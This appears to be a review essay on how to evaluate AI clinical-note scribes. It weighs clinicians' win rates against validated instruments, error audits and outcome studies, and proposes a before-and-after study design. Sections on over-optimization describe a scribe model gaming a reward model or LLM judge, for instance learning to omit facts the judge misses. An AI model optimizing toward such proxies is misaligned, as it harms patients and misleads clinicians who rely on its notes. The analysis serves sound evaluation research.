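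A scribe company could create similar pairs by asking clinicians to correct the facts in a draft and leave the wording otherwise unchanged. Each correction would have to be based on information in the model's input, or the training would teach the model to guess, as Jeong and colleagues found with clinicians' edits.

### What the LLaMA-Clinic study isolates

Physicians' choices were only the last of four stages in the training of LLaMA-Clinic:

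1. Further pretraining on hospital discharge summaries, to teach the model the language of clinical notes.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on notes that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had written in the team's "best practice" format.
3. Three rounds of DPO in which Gemini's note was always the preferred one and the model's own note the rejected one.
4. Two rounds of DPO on the choices of three internal medicine physicians.

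In the last stage, the physicians read a conversation and picked the best and worst of three notes drafted by the model. They were asked to consider whether each note was ready for clinical use, how much false information it contained and whether it followed the format. They were also asked to ignore errors of medical knowledge that were already in the conversation, and to choose the note that would be most helpful to them as clinicians.

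This procedure is better than asking for a quick preference between two drafts, because the physicians had the conversation available and a reason to check it. They also made small edits to the drafts they preferred, such as correcting wrong facts. The model learned from these edits as well as from the physicians' choices, so any improvement in accuracy could have come from either.

For the final test, three other physicians rated notes from 40 conversations on accuracy, completeness and readiness for real-world use. They rated LLaMA-Clinic's note "acceptable" or better on all three criteria in 90.4% of evaluations. A note with a small hallucination could still meet this standard, because the rubric defines acceptable accuracy as containing "some minor content" that is incorrect, fabricated or disconnected from the conversation.

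Raters judging readiness were asked which note the physician would prefer, and were told that the best one might need the fewest edits even if it contained a minor error. That wording may explain why the model's notes beat the doctors' on readiness but not on accuracy.

The study can't show what the physicians' choices added, because the final raters never scored notes the model wrote before stage four. Two of the three physicians who supplied the preferences said the notes had fewer hallucinations after the first round. Their feedback is useful, but they had worked on the training and probably knew which drafts were newer. In the blinded test, the finished model did roughly as well as the physicians on the team's own criteria. Gemini, the model it had learned from, scored highest on all three criteria.

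In stage three, word overlap with the reference notes rose from 0.31 to 0.52 for the assessment and plan. But Gemini had written those reference notes, so the increase mainly shows that the model learned to write like Gemini. None of these measures is a validated instrument for note quality.

### A large reported gain in nursing notes

The largest reported improvement comes from *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The team trained Mistral-7B to turn informal nursing notes about intensive care patients with heart failure into clear, professional language. Experts rated 100 notes from each source on a scale of 0 to 100, using five criteria the team had chosen.

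| Criterion | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2 | 79.6 | 14.4 |
| Completeness | 62.8 | 77.3 | 14.5 |
| Logical consistency | 67.4 | 81.5 | 14.1 |
| Readability | 76.1 | 87.2 | 11.1 |
| Structural clarity | 83.7 | 89.7 | 6.0 |

The paper has so many problems that its table deserves very little weight. The table shows larger improvements in accuracy and completeness than in structure. At face value this is encouraging, because someone worried that preference training mainly improves style would expect the opposite.

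The most serious error is in the example the paper uses to illustrate the improvement. The original note records that a patient's ventilator was down to an inspiratory pressure of 22, an end-expiratory pressure of 7.5 and 50% oxygen. The DPO-trained model's version gives the inspiratory pressure as 7.5 and leaves out the 22. It also adds that the oxygen had come down from 60% and the pressure from 12, neither of which is in the original. The untrained model also mislabelled the pressures, but it didn't invent any starting values. In the paper, the trained model's version nevertheless scores 79.6 for accuracy, compared with 65.2 for the untrained model's.

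Those two scores, and all 15 scores for the example's three rewritten versions, are also identical to the averages over 100 notes, so they are almost certainly not ratings of this one note. The original note gets only 60 for accuracy, even though it is the source of the facts.

The description of the training data is also inconsistent. According to the abstract, experts had verified the GPT outputs used as preferred examples, but the limitations section describes the pairs as synthetic and not validated by human experts. Either way, the labels followed a fixed ranking of sources rather than anyone's judgment of which of two particular notes was better. GPT's text ranked above Mistral's, and the nurses' original notes ranked last.

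Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. The gain of 6.0 points in structural clarity has a reported p-value of 0.12. If the published spreads of about 5 points are standard deviations over 100 notes, the gain is more than five times its standard error, and the p-value should be far below 0.001. The methods section gives β as 0.1, but the main model's fluency score is identical to that of the run with β at 0.05.

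Some of the references also need checking. One gives the journal *npj Digital Medicine* as *Nature Digital Medicine*, and two others give a range where an article number should be. These could be careless slips, but together with the other problems they make it unsafe to cite the study as evidence that DPO makes clinical notes more accurate.

### An error detector that predicts preferences less well

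Wang, Gao and colleagues, who developed LLaMA-Clinic, also built a model to check notes, described in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024). They started with good notes, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write plausible errors into them (false details, hallucinations and vague statements), and deleted sentences or whole problems to create omissions. They then trained a small Llama model to label each sentence, each medical problem and the note as a whole as correct or faulty. To compare notes, they multiplied the probabilities that each note's parts were correct.

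They gave this verifier two tests with 80 cases each:

| Test | Right choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the original note from among versions with inserted errors | 79 of 80 | 98.8% |
| Pick the physicians' favourite from three drafts by the note generator | 45 of 80 | 56.2% |

The two tests differ greatly in difficulty, which is the main reason their percentages can't show that physicians' preferences have little to do with errors. The team built the first test in the same way as the training data, where the faulty notes had nearly five faults each on average. The drafts in the second test all came from one model, so some of them may have been almost equally good.

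The highest score anyone could reach on the second test is also unknown, because Wang and colleagues don't report how often their internists agreed with each other. If a second physician would pick the same favourite only 60% of the time, a verifier that picks it 56% of the time is almost as good a guide as that physician. Wang and colleagues also tried collecting preferences from obstetricians and emergency physicians, who often disagreed with the internists about how long a note should be and whether it was for doctors or patients.

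The 56.2% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 67%. It is probably a little too high, because the team chose the version of the verifier that did best on these same 80 cases.

The verifier was trained only on inserted faults, not on physicians' choices, yet it picked their favourite far more often than the 33% expected by chance. Physicians therefore tended to prefer notes with fewer of the faults it had learned to detect. It is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from taste, noise or errors unlike the inserted ones. Finding out would require checking the three drafts in each case for errors by hand and counting how often physicians preferred the most accurate one.

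Wang and colleagues then had LLaMA-Clinic write 2,000 notes for each of 40 conversations and had different verifiers each choose the best one for each conversation. Physicians compared the chosen notes blind, and they preferred the notes chosen by verifiers that had done better on either of the two tests. But the physicians gave only preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chosen notes would have scored higher on an instrument.

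### Over-optimization

Choosing the highest-scoring of 2,000 drafts favours good drafts, but also drafts that the verifier overrates. This second effect can get worse as the number of drafts increases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in an early and influential experiment.

Human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a small reward model, either by picking the best of many answers or by reinforcement learning. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and then fell.

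When the researchers picked the best of n answers, the large model's score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true score is 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the true score follows a somewhat different curve, which also rises and then falls.

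The decline means that the reward model's errors were worse than ordinary noise. If half the variance in its scores were independent, normally distributed noise, a two-point gain in score would bring one point of real improvement, and more optimization would still help. The reward model may, for example, have been badly wrong about unusual answers, which become more common as optimization continues.

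A scribe company could see the same pattern, with the reward rising steadily while clinicians like the notes less. Asking the clinicians again would reveal this. If their preferences don't track quality, however, the notes can get worse while both the reward and the win rate rise. Gao and colleagues' experiment does not cover this second problem, because its stand-in for human judgment also defined quality. Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

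More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the improvement in an idealized setting:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

In this formula, s is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is large and p is 0.01, increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the limit by only 20%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, although these experiments again used a large reward model in place of people.

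Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who allows more change than the data can support risks over-optimization. They also cite earlier research that found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, so a company that trains its scribe with DPO may still have the problem. It should keep versions from several points in training and compare them on a measure of quality, since the last one may not be the best.

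### Training on an instrument's scores

A developer who distrusts clinicians' votes could instead train a model on PDSQI-9 scores. LLM judges can score a summary for a few cents, so a company could afford to score hundreds of thousands of drafts and reward the model for high totals. This might well produce better notes than training on votes, because PDSQI-9 at least has items for accuracy and thoroughness.

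But the score would no longer be independent evidence of improvement. It would be like the small reward model's score in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, which rose whether or not the answers were getting better. Suppose the judge detects wordiness but misses most omissions, as several LLM judges do. Leaving out a patient's allergy would then raise the brevity score slightly and usually leave the thoroughness score unchanged. Over thousands of training steps, the model could learn to omit facts whose absence the judge doesn't detect.

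Physicians who score the trained model's notes by hand on the same instrument may spot omissions that the judge overlooked, but they can't correct for gaps in the instrument itself. PDSQI-9 does not penalize a summary for repeating an error from an earlier note, so training on it does not reward a model for flagging a doubtful diagnosis. Even careful scoring with the same form won't reveal this problem, and detecting it requires a measure that wasn't used in training.

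An instrument can lose some of its independence even if nobody trains on its scores directly. A company might train 20 versions of its scribe, score each on PDQI-9 and release the best. If all 20 are equally good and chance moves each average by about 0.1 points, the winner will typically look almost 0.2 points better than it is. Scoring it again on new visits removes this chance gain. A company might also give the nine items to the clinicians who supply the preferences. This is a sensible way to get more careful choices, but a higher PDQI-9 score afterwards would partly show that the model had learned to write notes that score well on those items.

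### The missing before-and-after comparison

To show that preference training improved clinical notes, a study would need notes from the same model before and after that training. It would also need both a win rate and a score on a validated instrument for those notes. None of these four studies has all three:

| Study | Preferred examples | Before and after preference training? | Win rate? | Validated note instrument? |
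|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, LLaMA-Clinic | Gemini's notes, then physicians' choices | Only word overlap, for the Gemini stage | No | No |
| Savage and colleagues, summaries | GPT-4's summaries | Yes | No | No, a five-point rating by GPT-4 |
| Fan and colleagues, nursing notes | Mainly GPT's rewritten notes | Yes | No | No, the team's own criteria |
| Hu and colleagues, X-ray reports | Radiologists' findings in the model's style | Yes | No | No, automated comparison with radiologists' reports |

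This is the main gap in the evidence. The studies that collected both preferences and quality scores don't fill it, and Jeong and colleagues' PDSQI-9 scores come from supervised training rather than preference training.

Another group could fill this gap without a new product or a large trial, because the LLaMA-Clinic team has published its code, its physicians' preferences and its test data. The group could repeat the last stage of training, use the models from before and after that stage to write notes for the 40 test conversations, and ask physicians both to choose between the notes and to score them on PDQI-9. Training another version without the physicians' corrections would show how much of any improvement came from their choices alone.

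## Error counts and results in clinical use as further evidence

A win rate and a PDQI-9 score both depend on a reader's impression of the note, so a fluent note with a wrong dose can do well on both. For an error count, a reviewer instead compares the note with its source and adds up the hallucinations and omissions. A pleasant layout should have little effect on the total, although the reviewer must still judge which omissions matter.

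### An audit of three commercial scribes

In August 2026, researchers at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, published *One note in three*, an unusually detailed error count. They used none of the company's products in the study, but they have a commercial interest in hospitals taking evaluation seriously.

They ran three scribes, which they call A, B and C, on 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves and planted details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of them. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation, in different templates, and the others wrote one, which made 565 notes after a couple of gaps. The count had three steps:

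1. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The researchers kept the 5,898 candidates that the model had rated as important enough.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed every remaining candidate against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model decided when they disagreed. In the end, 618 candidates survived.

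At least one of these verified errors appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Different readings could find the same error, so the 618 verified errors include many duplicates and probably correspond to about 265 distinct errors. The duplicates don't affect the 31.3% figure, because it counts each note only once.

In one consultation, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer when asked about allergies, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin, a drug the patient might have needed urgently. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. A clinician comparing two drafts without the recording would have been unlikely to notice the halved dose or the invented allergy.

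The set-up inflated the counts of some kinds of error because none of the scribes had access to a patient record. A product connected to one might not have invented the names, sexes and dates that the audit counted. Without those errors, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%. But the count leaves out any errors that all twelve readings missed, and LLM judges are prone to miss omissions.

The study's physician author reviewed a sample without knowing the models' verdicts and upheld 20 of 21 verified errors. An outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the two clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them an alleged error. These two accepted 45 of 46 items, so this check can't show which explanation is right.

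### How the review instruction changes the count

The researchers then measured how much the result depended on their method. They had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. The model was now told to keep any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, rather than to reject whatever it could. A reviewer who is lenient in this way accepts more of the alleged errors, which makes the notes look worse.

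| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

An error count therefore also depends on the standard its reviewers apply, and there is no outside standard for judging which of these rates is right. A scribe company could advertise a low error rate merely because its reviewers dismissed most complaints. The hallucination rates in Suki's comparison, 31% for its software and 20% for physicians, have the same weakness because they rest on a single yes-or-no question.

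Someone checking a win rate needs to know which of two systems makes more errors, and can apply the same standard to both. Doing so should cancel out some of the effect of strictness, but the audit gives reason to doubt that it will cancel out all of it. Under the strict standard, the share of candidates that survived review was about 4.5 times as high for the highest scribe as for the lowest. Under the lenient standard, it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking.

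The standard also affects some kinds of error more than others. Of the candidates from the search for invented content, 24.6% survived strict review, compared with 6.1% of those from the search for omissions, partly because the models often rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note. If preference training made a scribe's notes shorter, with fewer inventions but more omissions, a strict count might show an improvement where a more lenient one showed a decline. Evaluators should therefore report the two kinds of error separately and under more than one standard.

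Under a lenient standard for what counts as an error, nearly every note has at least one, so the share of notes with an error doesn't distinguish good scribes from bad ones. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, by a team at Suki, for example, LLM judges found at least one omission in 97% of notes. The share of facts left out of each note still varied, so it was a more useful measure.

The Composo audit included no notes by clinicians, which can contain errors too. In the Suki study, clinicians checked 40 reference notes, which researchers use as models of good documentation, from ACI-Bench, the public collection that also supplied the audit's 45 US visits. After the team settled disagreements between the clinicians and its LLM judges, 32 of the 40 notes contained a hallucination and all 40 left out information they should have included. In the audit, only 28.3% of the scribes' notes on ACI-Bench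 visits had a verified error of any kind. The two teams applied very different standards, so these results don't show that scribes write better notes than the reference notes. To compare AI and human notes, one team would have to review both in the same way.

### AI and human notes from the same recordings

The Veterans Health Administration study of 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians compared their notes directly, but used blind ratings on a modified PDQI-9 instead of error counts. Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington was the lead author, and the study appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the human notes scored higher in all five cases.

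The gap between the human and AI notes varied a lot by case. For a visit about acute low back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). The gap was much smaller for chest pain (42.2 against 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 against 32.8), according to epocrates. The AI notes scored furthest below the human notes on thoroughness (by 1.23 points out of 5), organization (1.06) and usefulness (1.03).

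These figures suggest that the back pain case had a large influence on the overall result. If no other item had a deficit above 1.03, the average gap per case, summed over all ten items, is at most about 10.5 points. If the five cases count equally, the back pain case alone contributes 4.7 points to that average (a fifth of 23.5), which is more than two fifths of it.

Poor sound may explain part of the gap. According to NEJM Clinician, people spoke with accents in two of the five recordings, there was background noise in one, and both speakers wore masks in one. A language model can't write a thorough note from words that the speech recognition missed, and training it on clinicians' preferences won't recover them. Poor sound could also help explain why the result differs from Suki's, where the AI notes scored 0.43 points higher than the physicians' notes on thoroughness. Suki's team excluded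 visits without usable sound and tested only its own software.

The scribes' notes were drafts that no clinician had corrected. Reddy's team concluded that scribes are useful for producing drafts that need review, not as a substitute for notes by clinicians. The study is good evidence that the drafts were worse than the notes people wrote from the same recordings, but it doesn't show how the drafts would have compared once clinicians had reviewed and signed them.

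### What clinicians report in use

Clinicians who use scribes are often happier with them than these scores suggest. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial at UCLA Health, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner et al., 2025). For two months, 238 physicians in 14 specialties had access to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its competitor Nabla, or neither.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians with the AI scribe Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while a control group without a scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds. The 23-second difference is statistically significant. DAX, another AI scribe, made no clear difference to time. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so if the 23-second difference came entirely from those visits, Nabla saved about 80 seconds per note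 when it was used.

Both scribe groups scored almost three points better than the control group on a scale from 10 to 50 that covers burnout, stress and the work environment. Lukac and colleagues think this result needs confirmation in larger trials. The same physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns.

These answers are compatible because doctors can be satisfied with a tool for reasons other than the quality of its notes. A doctor may think the drafts are mediocre but be glad to look at the patient instead of the keyboard, or to get home earlier. Satisfaction can therefore rise while note quality stays the same or falls. The trial can't show what happened to note quality because it measured inaccuracies with a survey, and physicians could report only the errors they had noticed.

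Clinicians' impressions can be unreliable even about their own time. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic. The software's logs showed that even the heaviest users saved an average of only 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The survey and the logs covered somewhat different work, which may explain part of the gap. Omissions from a note are harder to notice than a long evening of work, because a clinician who has forgotten an allergy has no cue that the draft left it out.

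Studies without a control group can also exaggerate the benefits. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Some of that drop might have happened without a scribe, just as UCLA's control group got faster without one. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pools many such studies, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty.

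A trial of this kind could also have independent raters score a sample of notes. *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes*, a trial of an earlier dictation system, did this for 100 notes from each group, using the nine-item PDQI-9. The totals were almost identical, at 34.8 with the new system and 35.2 without it.

### Edits and complaints

Companies that make scribes have cheaper evidence from daily use, since clinicians edit the drafts and sometimes complain about them. A falling number of edits looks like a sign of better drafts, but Jeong and colleagues show how many different things an edit can mean. They classify edits by three questions:

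- Does the edit change the clinical content, or only the layout and style?
- Does the information given to the model support the change?
- Would clinicians in general want it, or does it reflect one person's habits?

A simple count of clinicians' edits gives the same weight to corrections, additions and changes of style. A clinician who changes "left" to "right" because the patient complained about the right knee is correcting an error in the draft. One who adds a lab result that nobody mentioned in the visit is adding something the note needed but the scribe couldn't have supplied. One who turns a paragraph into bullet points is making a change that a colleague might not have made.

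Edits can also become rarer because clinicians read less carefully. Suppose drafts contain two errors on average and clinicians catch half of them, making one correction per note. A new version contains three errors, but it reads so well that clinicians catch only a quarter of them. Corrections fall by 25%, to 0.75 per note, which looks like an improvement, but the errors left in the signed note more than double, from 1 to 2.25. *One note in three* reports that participants in a workshop held by the UK medicines regulator warned that clinicians may check less as a product proves reliable.

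Users who complain can also explain why. *Objectify, Don't Delete*, from November 2026, started from a year of feedback on Suki's scribe, with 10,801 rated notes and 3,496 comments. Among users who left an unfavourable comment, about 10% complained that information was in the wrong section. Misplaced information is hard to measure. When the team deliberately moved sentences into the wrong section and asked an LLM judge whether anything was misplaced, the judge found all 126 planted errors but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes.

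The team therefore split the complaint into narrower questions, such as whether the history section contains a plan. With these, it detected 109 of the 126 errors and had far fewer false alarms (2% to 26% per question). Part of this advantage came from more careful prompts. With equally careful prompts, the narrow questions were still more precise individually, but the single broad question worked better for deciding whether a note as a whole had a problem.

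Planted errors were a poor guide to real complaints. The narrow questions detected only 13% of the misplacement that clinicians had marked in actual notes. In the 249 cases where a comment named a type of defect, the amount of that defect the judges found had almost no correlation with the note's rating (0.01). Errors by the judges probably explain some of this, but clinicians also complain about what bothers them, which may not be the most common fault in the note. Complaints are useful for deciding what to measure, but counting them is a weak measure of quality, and the count misses omissions that clinicians don't notice.

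### After the note is signed

In their editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) ask whether studies of scribes measure what matters. They accept that scribes reduce the documentation burden and often write reasonable notes. But they argue that nobody knows whether scribes are safe, because researchers have not compared clinical outcomes when clinicians use scribes with outcomes when they take notes in other ways.

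They worry partly because clinicians think as they write. To summarize a visit, a doctor has to decide what is important and test the diagnosis against the findings, and a doctor who approves a finished draft may skip that work. Even a perfectly accurate note could then accompany worse reasoning, which no rating of the note would reveal. This is plausible but mostly untested. The editorial cites a system that drafts pre-anaesthesia assessments. Experts rated most of its drafts positively but judged that about one in six would harm decision-making.

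Coiera and Fraile-Navarro acknowledge the counterargument that exhausted clinicians make mistakes, so a scribe that relieves them might prevent more errors than it introduces. Counting errors in notes can't show whether it does, because the errors it prevents might be in prescriptions or diagnoses.

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, replied that researchers should follow errors after the clinician signs the note. Other clinicians copy from the note, referral letters summarize it, and other AI tools read it. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that the patient mentioned it.

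Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci's *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (November 2026) tested how AI-written text in a patient's record affects later summaries. The researchers used the records of 300 hospital admissions from before clinicians had language models. One model summarized the existing notes, and the researchers inserted its summaries into the record. A second model then read the whole record and summarized the hospital stay.

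Inserting the AI summaries made the final summary slightly worse. When inserted text made up half the record, an LLM judge rated accuracy 0.47 points lower, out of 5, with AI summaries than with the same amount of text copied from clinicians' notes. The content of the AI summaries apparently caused the decline. Length alone doesn't explain it, because the copied text was equally long. AI wording doesn't seem to explain it either, because having a model paraphrase the copied notes didn't measurably change the final summaries' word overlap with doctors' own summaries. The effect was about half as large as the variation between two attempts by the same model, but word overlap fell for all seven models tested as readers.

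The team also added a diagnosis to existing notes as an unconfirmed possibility. Diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main condition reappeared in 24.6% of the later summaries, almost always still as possibilities. Standard quality scores did not detect the change. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases considered only 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

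These results matter for scribes partly because scribe notes may be longer. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports this from a study of scribes in use. But Liu and colleagues inserted summaries of old notes rather than notes of new visits, so they haven't shown that a longer scribe note does harm. Their results are better evidence that small distortions can matter. If a scribe records a worry the patient mentioned as a diagnosis under consideration, raters may barely mark the note down, yet the idea can stay in the record and influence later care.

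### What each measure can detect

| Measure | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between drafts | Which draft clinicians would rather use, including for reasons no form lists | Errors they can't see, and how much better one draft is |
| Rating instrument | Strengths and weaknesses of the document, item by item | Differences between notes near the top of the scale, and errors the rater doesn't check |
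| Error count against the source | Invented, altered and missing facts | Poor emphasis or readability, facts nobody said aloud, and errors the reviewing standard excuses |
| Edits and complaints | Problems that cost clinicians time in real use | Errors that nobody notices |
| Satisfaction, burnout and time | Whether the tool makes work easier | Whether the notes are right |
| Follow-up after signing | Whether an error spreads or changes care | Errors that leave no trace in later records |

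An error count is the most useful addition to a win rate because it covers the errors that readers are least likely to notice. It can't replace the other measures, because a word-for-word transcript would have no inventions or omissions but would still be a terrible note.

### Note scores and patient outcomes

None of these measures shows that patients do better with better notes, and there seems to be no study linking AI notes' scores to patient outcomes. The nearest test is Edwards, Neri and colleagues' *Association of note quality and quality of care* (2014), which PSNet summarized. It used a nine-item checklist to record what 239 notes by 111 physicians contained. About 19% had no medication list and 18% had no follow-up information, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: Note Quality, Clinical Quality Unrelated*. Clinical outcomes were unrelated to what the physicians had included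 or left out. A checklist of this kind records whether a section is present, not whether it is correct, so the result leaves open whether accuracy affects outcomes.

Scores based on medical records can predict outcomes when they cover the care itself. In *Association of the Paediatric Admission Quality of Care score with mortality*, researchers in Kenya scored how closely hospitals had followed guidelines when treating sick children. Children with higher scores had lower odds of dying. Missing documentation lowers this score, so the score partly reflects the quality of the records. But good treatment probably explains most of the association, and a scribe that filled in the same records more completely would not improve the treatment.

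A direct test on scribes would have to be very large. Suppose errors in notes harmed patients in 1% of visits with one scribe and 0.8% with another. A trial would need about 35,000 visits per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more because visits to the same physician aren't independent. If physicians used the scribes in only a third of visits, as in the trial by Lukac and colleagues, the difference between the groups would shrink to a third of its size and the trial would need roughly nine times as many visits. That trial had about 24,000 visits in each scribe group and recorded one mild adverse event.

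Tracking individual errors, as Sorin and Klang propose, would require far fewer patients. Researchers could start with signed notes that contain a verified error and check whether the next clinician corrected, repeated or acted on it. This would show how notes cause harm and roughly how often, but not whether scribes prevent other harm by making clinicians less tired.

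## How to design a check of win rates against note quality

The missing before-and-after comparison of preference training needs several ways of judging the notes that don't all fail in the same way, but it doesn't need a trial large enough to measure harm to patients. Suppose a company has trained its scribe on clinicians' choices, and clinicians now prefer the new notes. The study below would test whether the new notes are also better.

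### What the win rate is supposed to show

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that researchers validate a proposed interpretation or use of a score, not the score itself, and that more ambitious claims need more support. "Clinicians like these prefer the new notes" needs little more than a fair vote. "The new notes are better", the claim this study tests, also needs evidence that the vote reflects quality. "Hospitals should switch" is a claim about use, so it needs evidence about the consequences of switching, even if the notes are better.

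Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* distinguishes two ways the claim can fail. A measure may leave out part of the construct ("construct underrepresentation"), or it may respond to something that isn't part of it ("construct-irrelevant variance"). A vote by clinicians who have no recording probably does both, because it largely leaves out accuracy and responds to layout. Messick holds that both problems affect every assessment, so PDQI-9 has them too. It has no item for how well a note conveys doubt, and a rater who likes the layout may raise all nine scores.

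In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discuss a case in which coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test. The test is a valid measure of how well the pupils think if they also do better at school, but a poor one if only their test scores rise. Preference training similarly coaches a model to raise its win rate, so the study has to check whether note quality also improved.

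The instrument score can be wrong too, so it shouldn't be treated as the truth when checking the win rate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learning that the psychiatrist called one patient rigid partly for straightening a desk blotter. The ratings in that case may be no better than the test. But a measure can also come to deserve more trust than the standard it started from. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt, and later trusted them over touch because they gave more consistent results. PDQI-9 started from physicians' general impressions, and it would deserve more trust than those impressions if its scores predicted verified errors better.

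### Two versions of one model

The company runs the models from just before and just after preference training on the same transcripts, with the same instructions and settings. If it also changed the prompt, nobody could tell which change had helped. It picks the final version before the test begins, because picking the best scorer afterwards would exaggerate the gain.

Comparing scribes from different companies would be weaker evidence than comparing one model before and after training, which holds model size fixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that when researchers look for the abilities behind many benchmark scores, the main "ability" they extract is often little more than model size, because larger models do better on almost everything. Larger models could likewise write notes that are both more fluent and more accurate, so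 win rates and note quality could rise together across scribes even if clinicians were voting only for fluency.

A third version of the model would help if the company can afford it. This version gets the same amount of extra training, but only on the preferred notes. Without it, the company couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the clinicians' comparisons or just from more training on good notes.

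The visits should be a random sample of the scribe's everyday work, and none should come from the training data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling even in part. The company may want to add more complicated visits and weight the results accordingly. Ekstrom recommends doing the same with multilingual and interpreted visits, for which there is very little evidence.

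### Separate groups of raters

One group of clinicians sees the two notes side by side and votes for the better one. The notes appear in random order, with no label that would let the clinicians learn to recognize a version. The group excludes anyone who supplied preferences for training, because otherwise the win rate might only show that the model had learned the habits of a few particular people.

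One group compares the notes and a different group scores them on PDQI-9, so the two measures can't agree just because people want to be consistent. Each scorer rates both notes from a visit, so strict and lenient scorers affect both versions equally. Scorers rate the two notes a few weeks apart, in random order, which makes it harder for them to compare one note with the other.

The scorers need training. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, senior physicians scored three example cases, used them in a live training session, and had the raters practise on three more before the actual scoring began. The voters should not get this training, because it would teach them to apply the instrument's criteria in place of their own.

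Both the scorers and the voters get the recording and transcript. If only the scorers had them and the voters chose a note with a wrong dose, the disagreement might come from what each group could check rather than how it judges. But clinicians who vote on notes in practice often have no recording, so a smaller, separate group of voters should see only the notes. The difference between the two voting groups' win rates then shows how much being unable to see some errors affects the usual kind of vote. Having the same people vote again after hearing the recording would be cheaper, but some would probably stick to their first choice.

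Even separate groups can share a preference, such as for a familiar layout, so the study also needs an error count. Reviewers shouldn't know which version produced each note. They list the relevant facts in the recording before they open either note, then look for each fact in both, which makes omissions easier to spot. They also mark statements that the recording doesn't support. They record omissions and hallucinations separately, rate how serious each one is, and apply both a strict and a lenient standard. A language model can suggest errors, as long as it didn't also supply preferences for training.

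Finally, the company mixes in about 50 extra notes, each with a deliberate error such as a changed dose or a deleted allergy. If the scorers don't mark these notes down, an unchanged score in the main comparison is not evidence that quality stayed the same.

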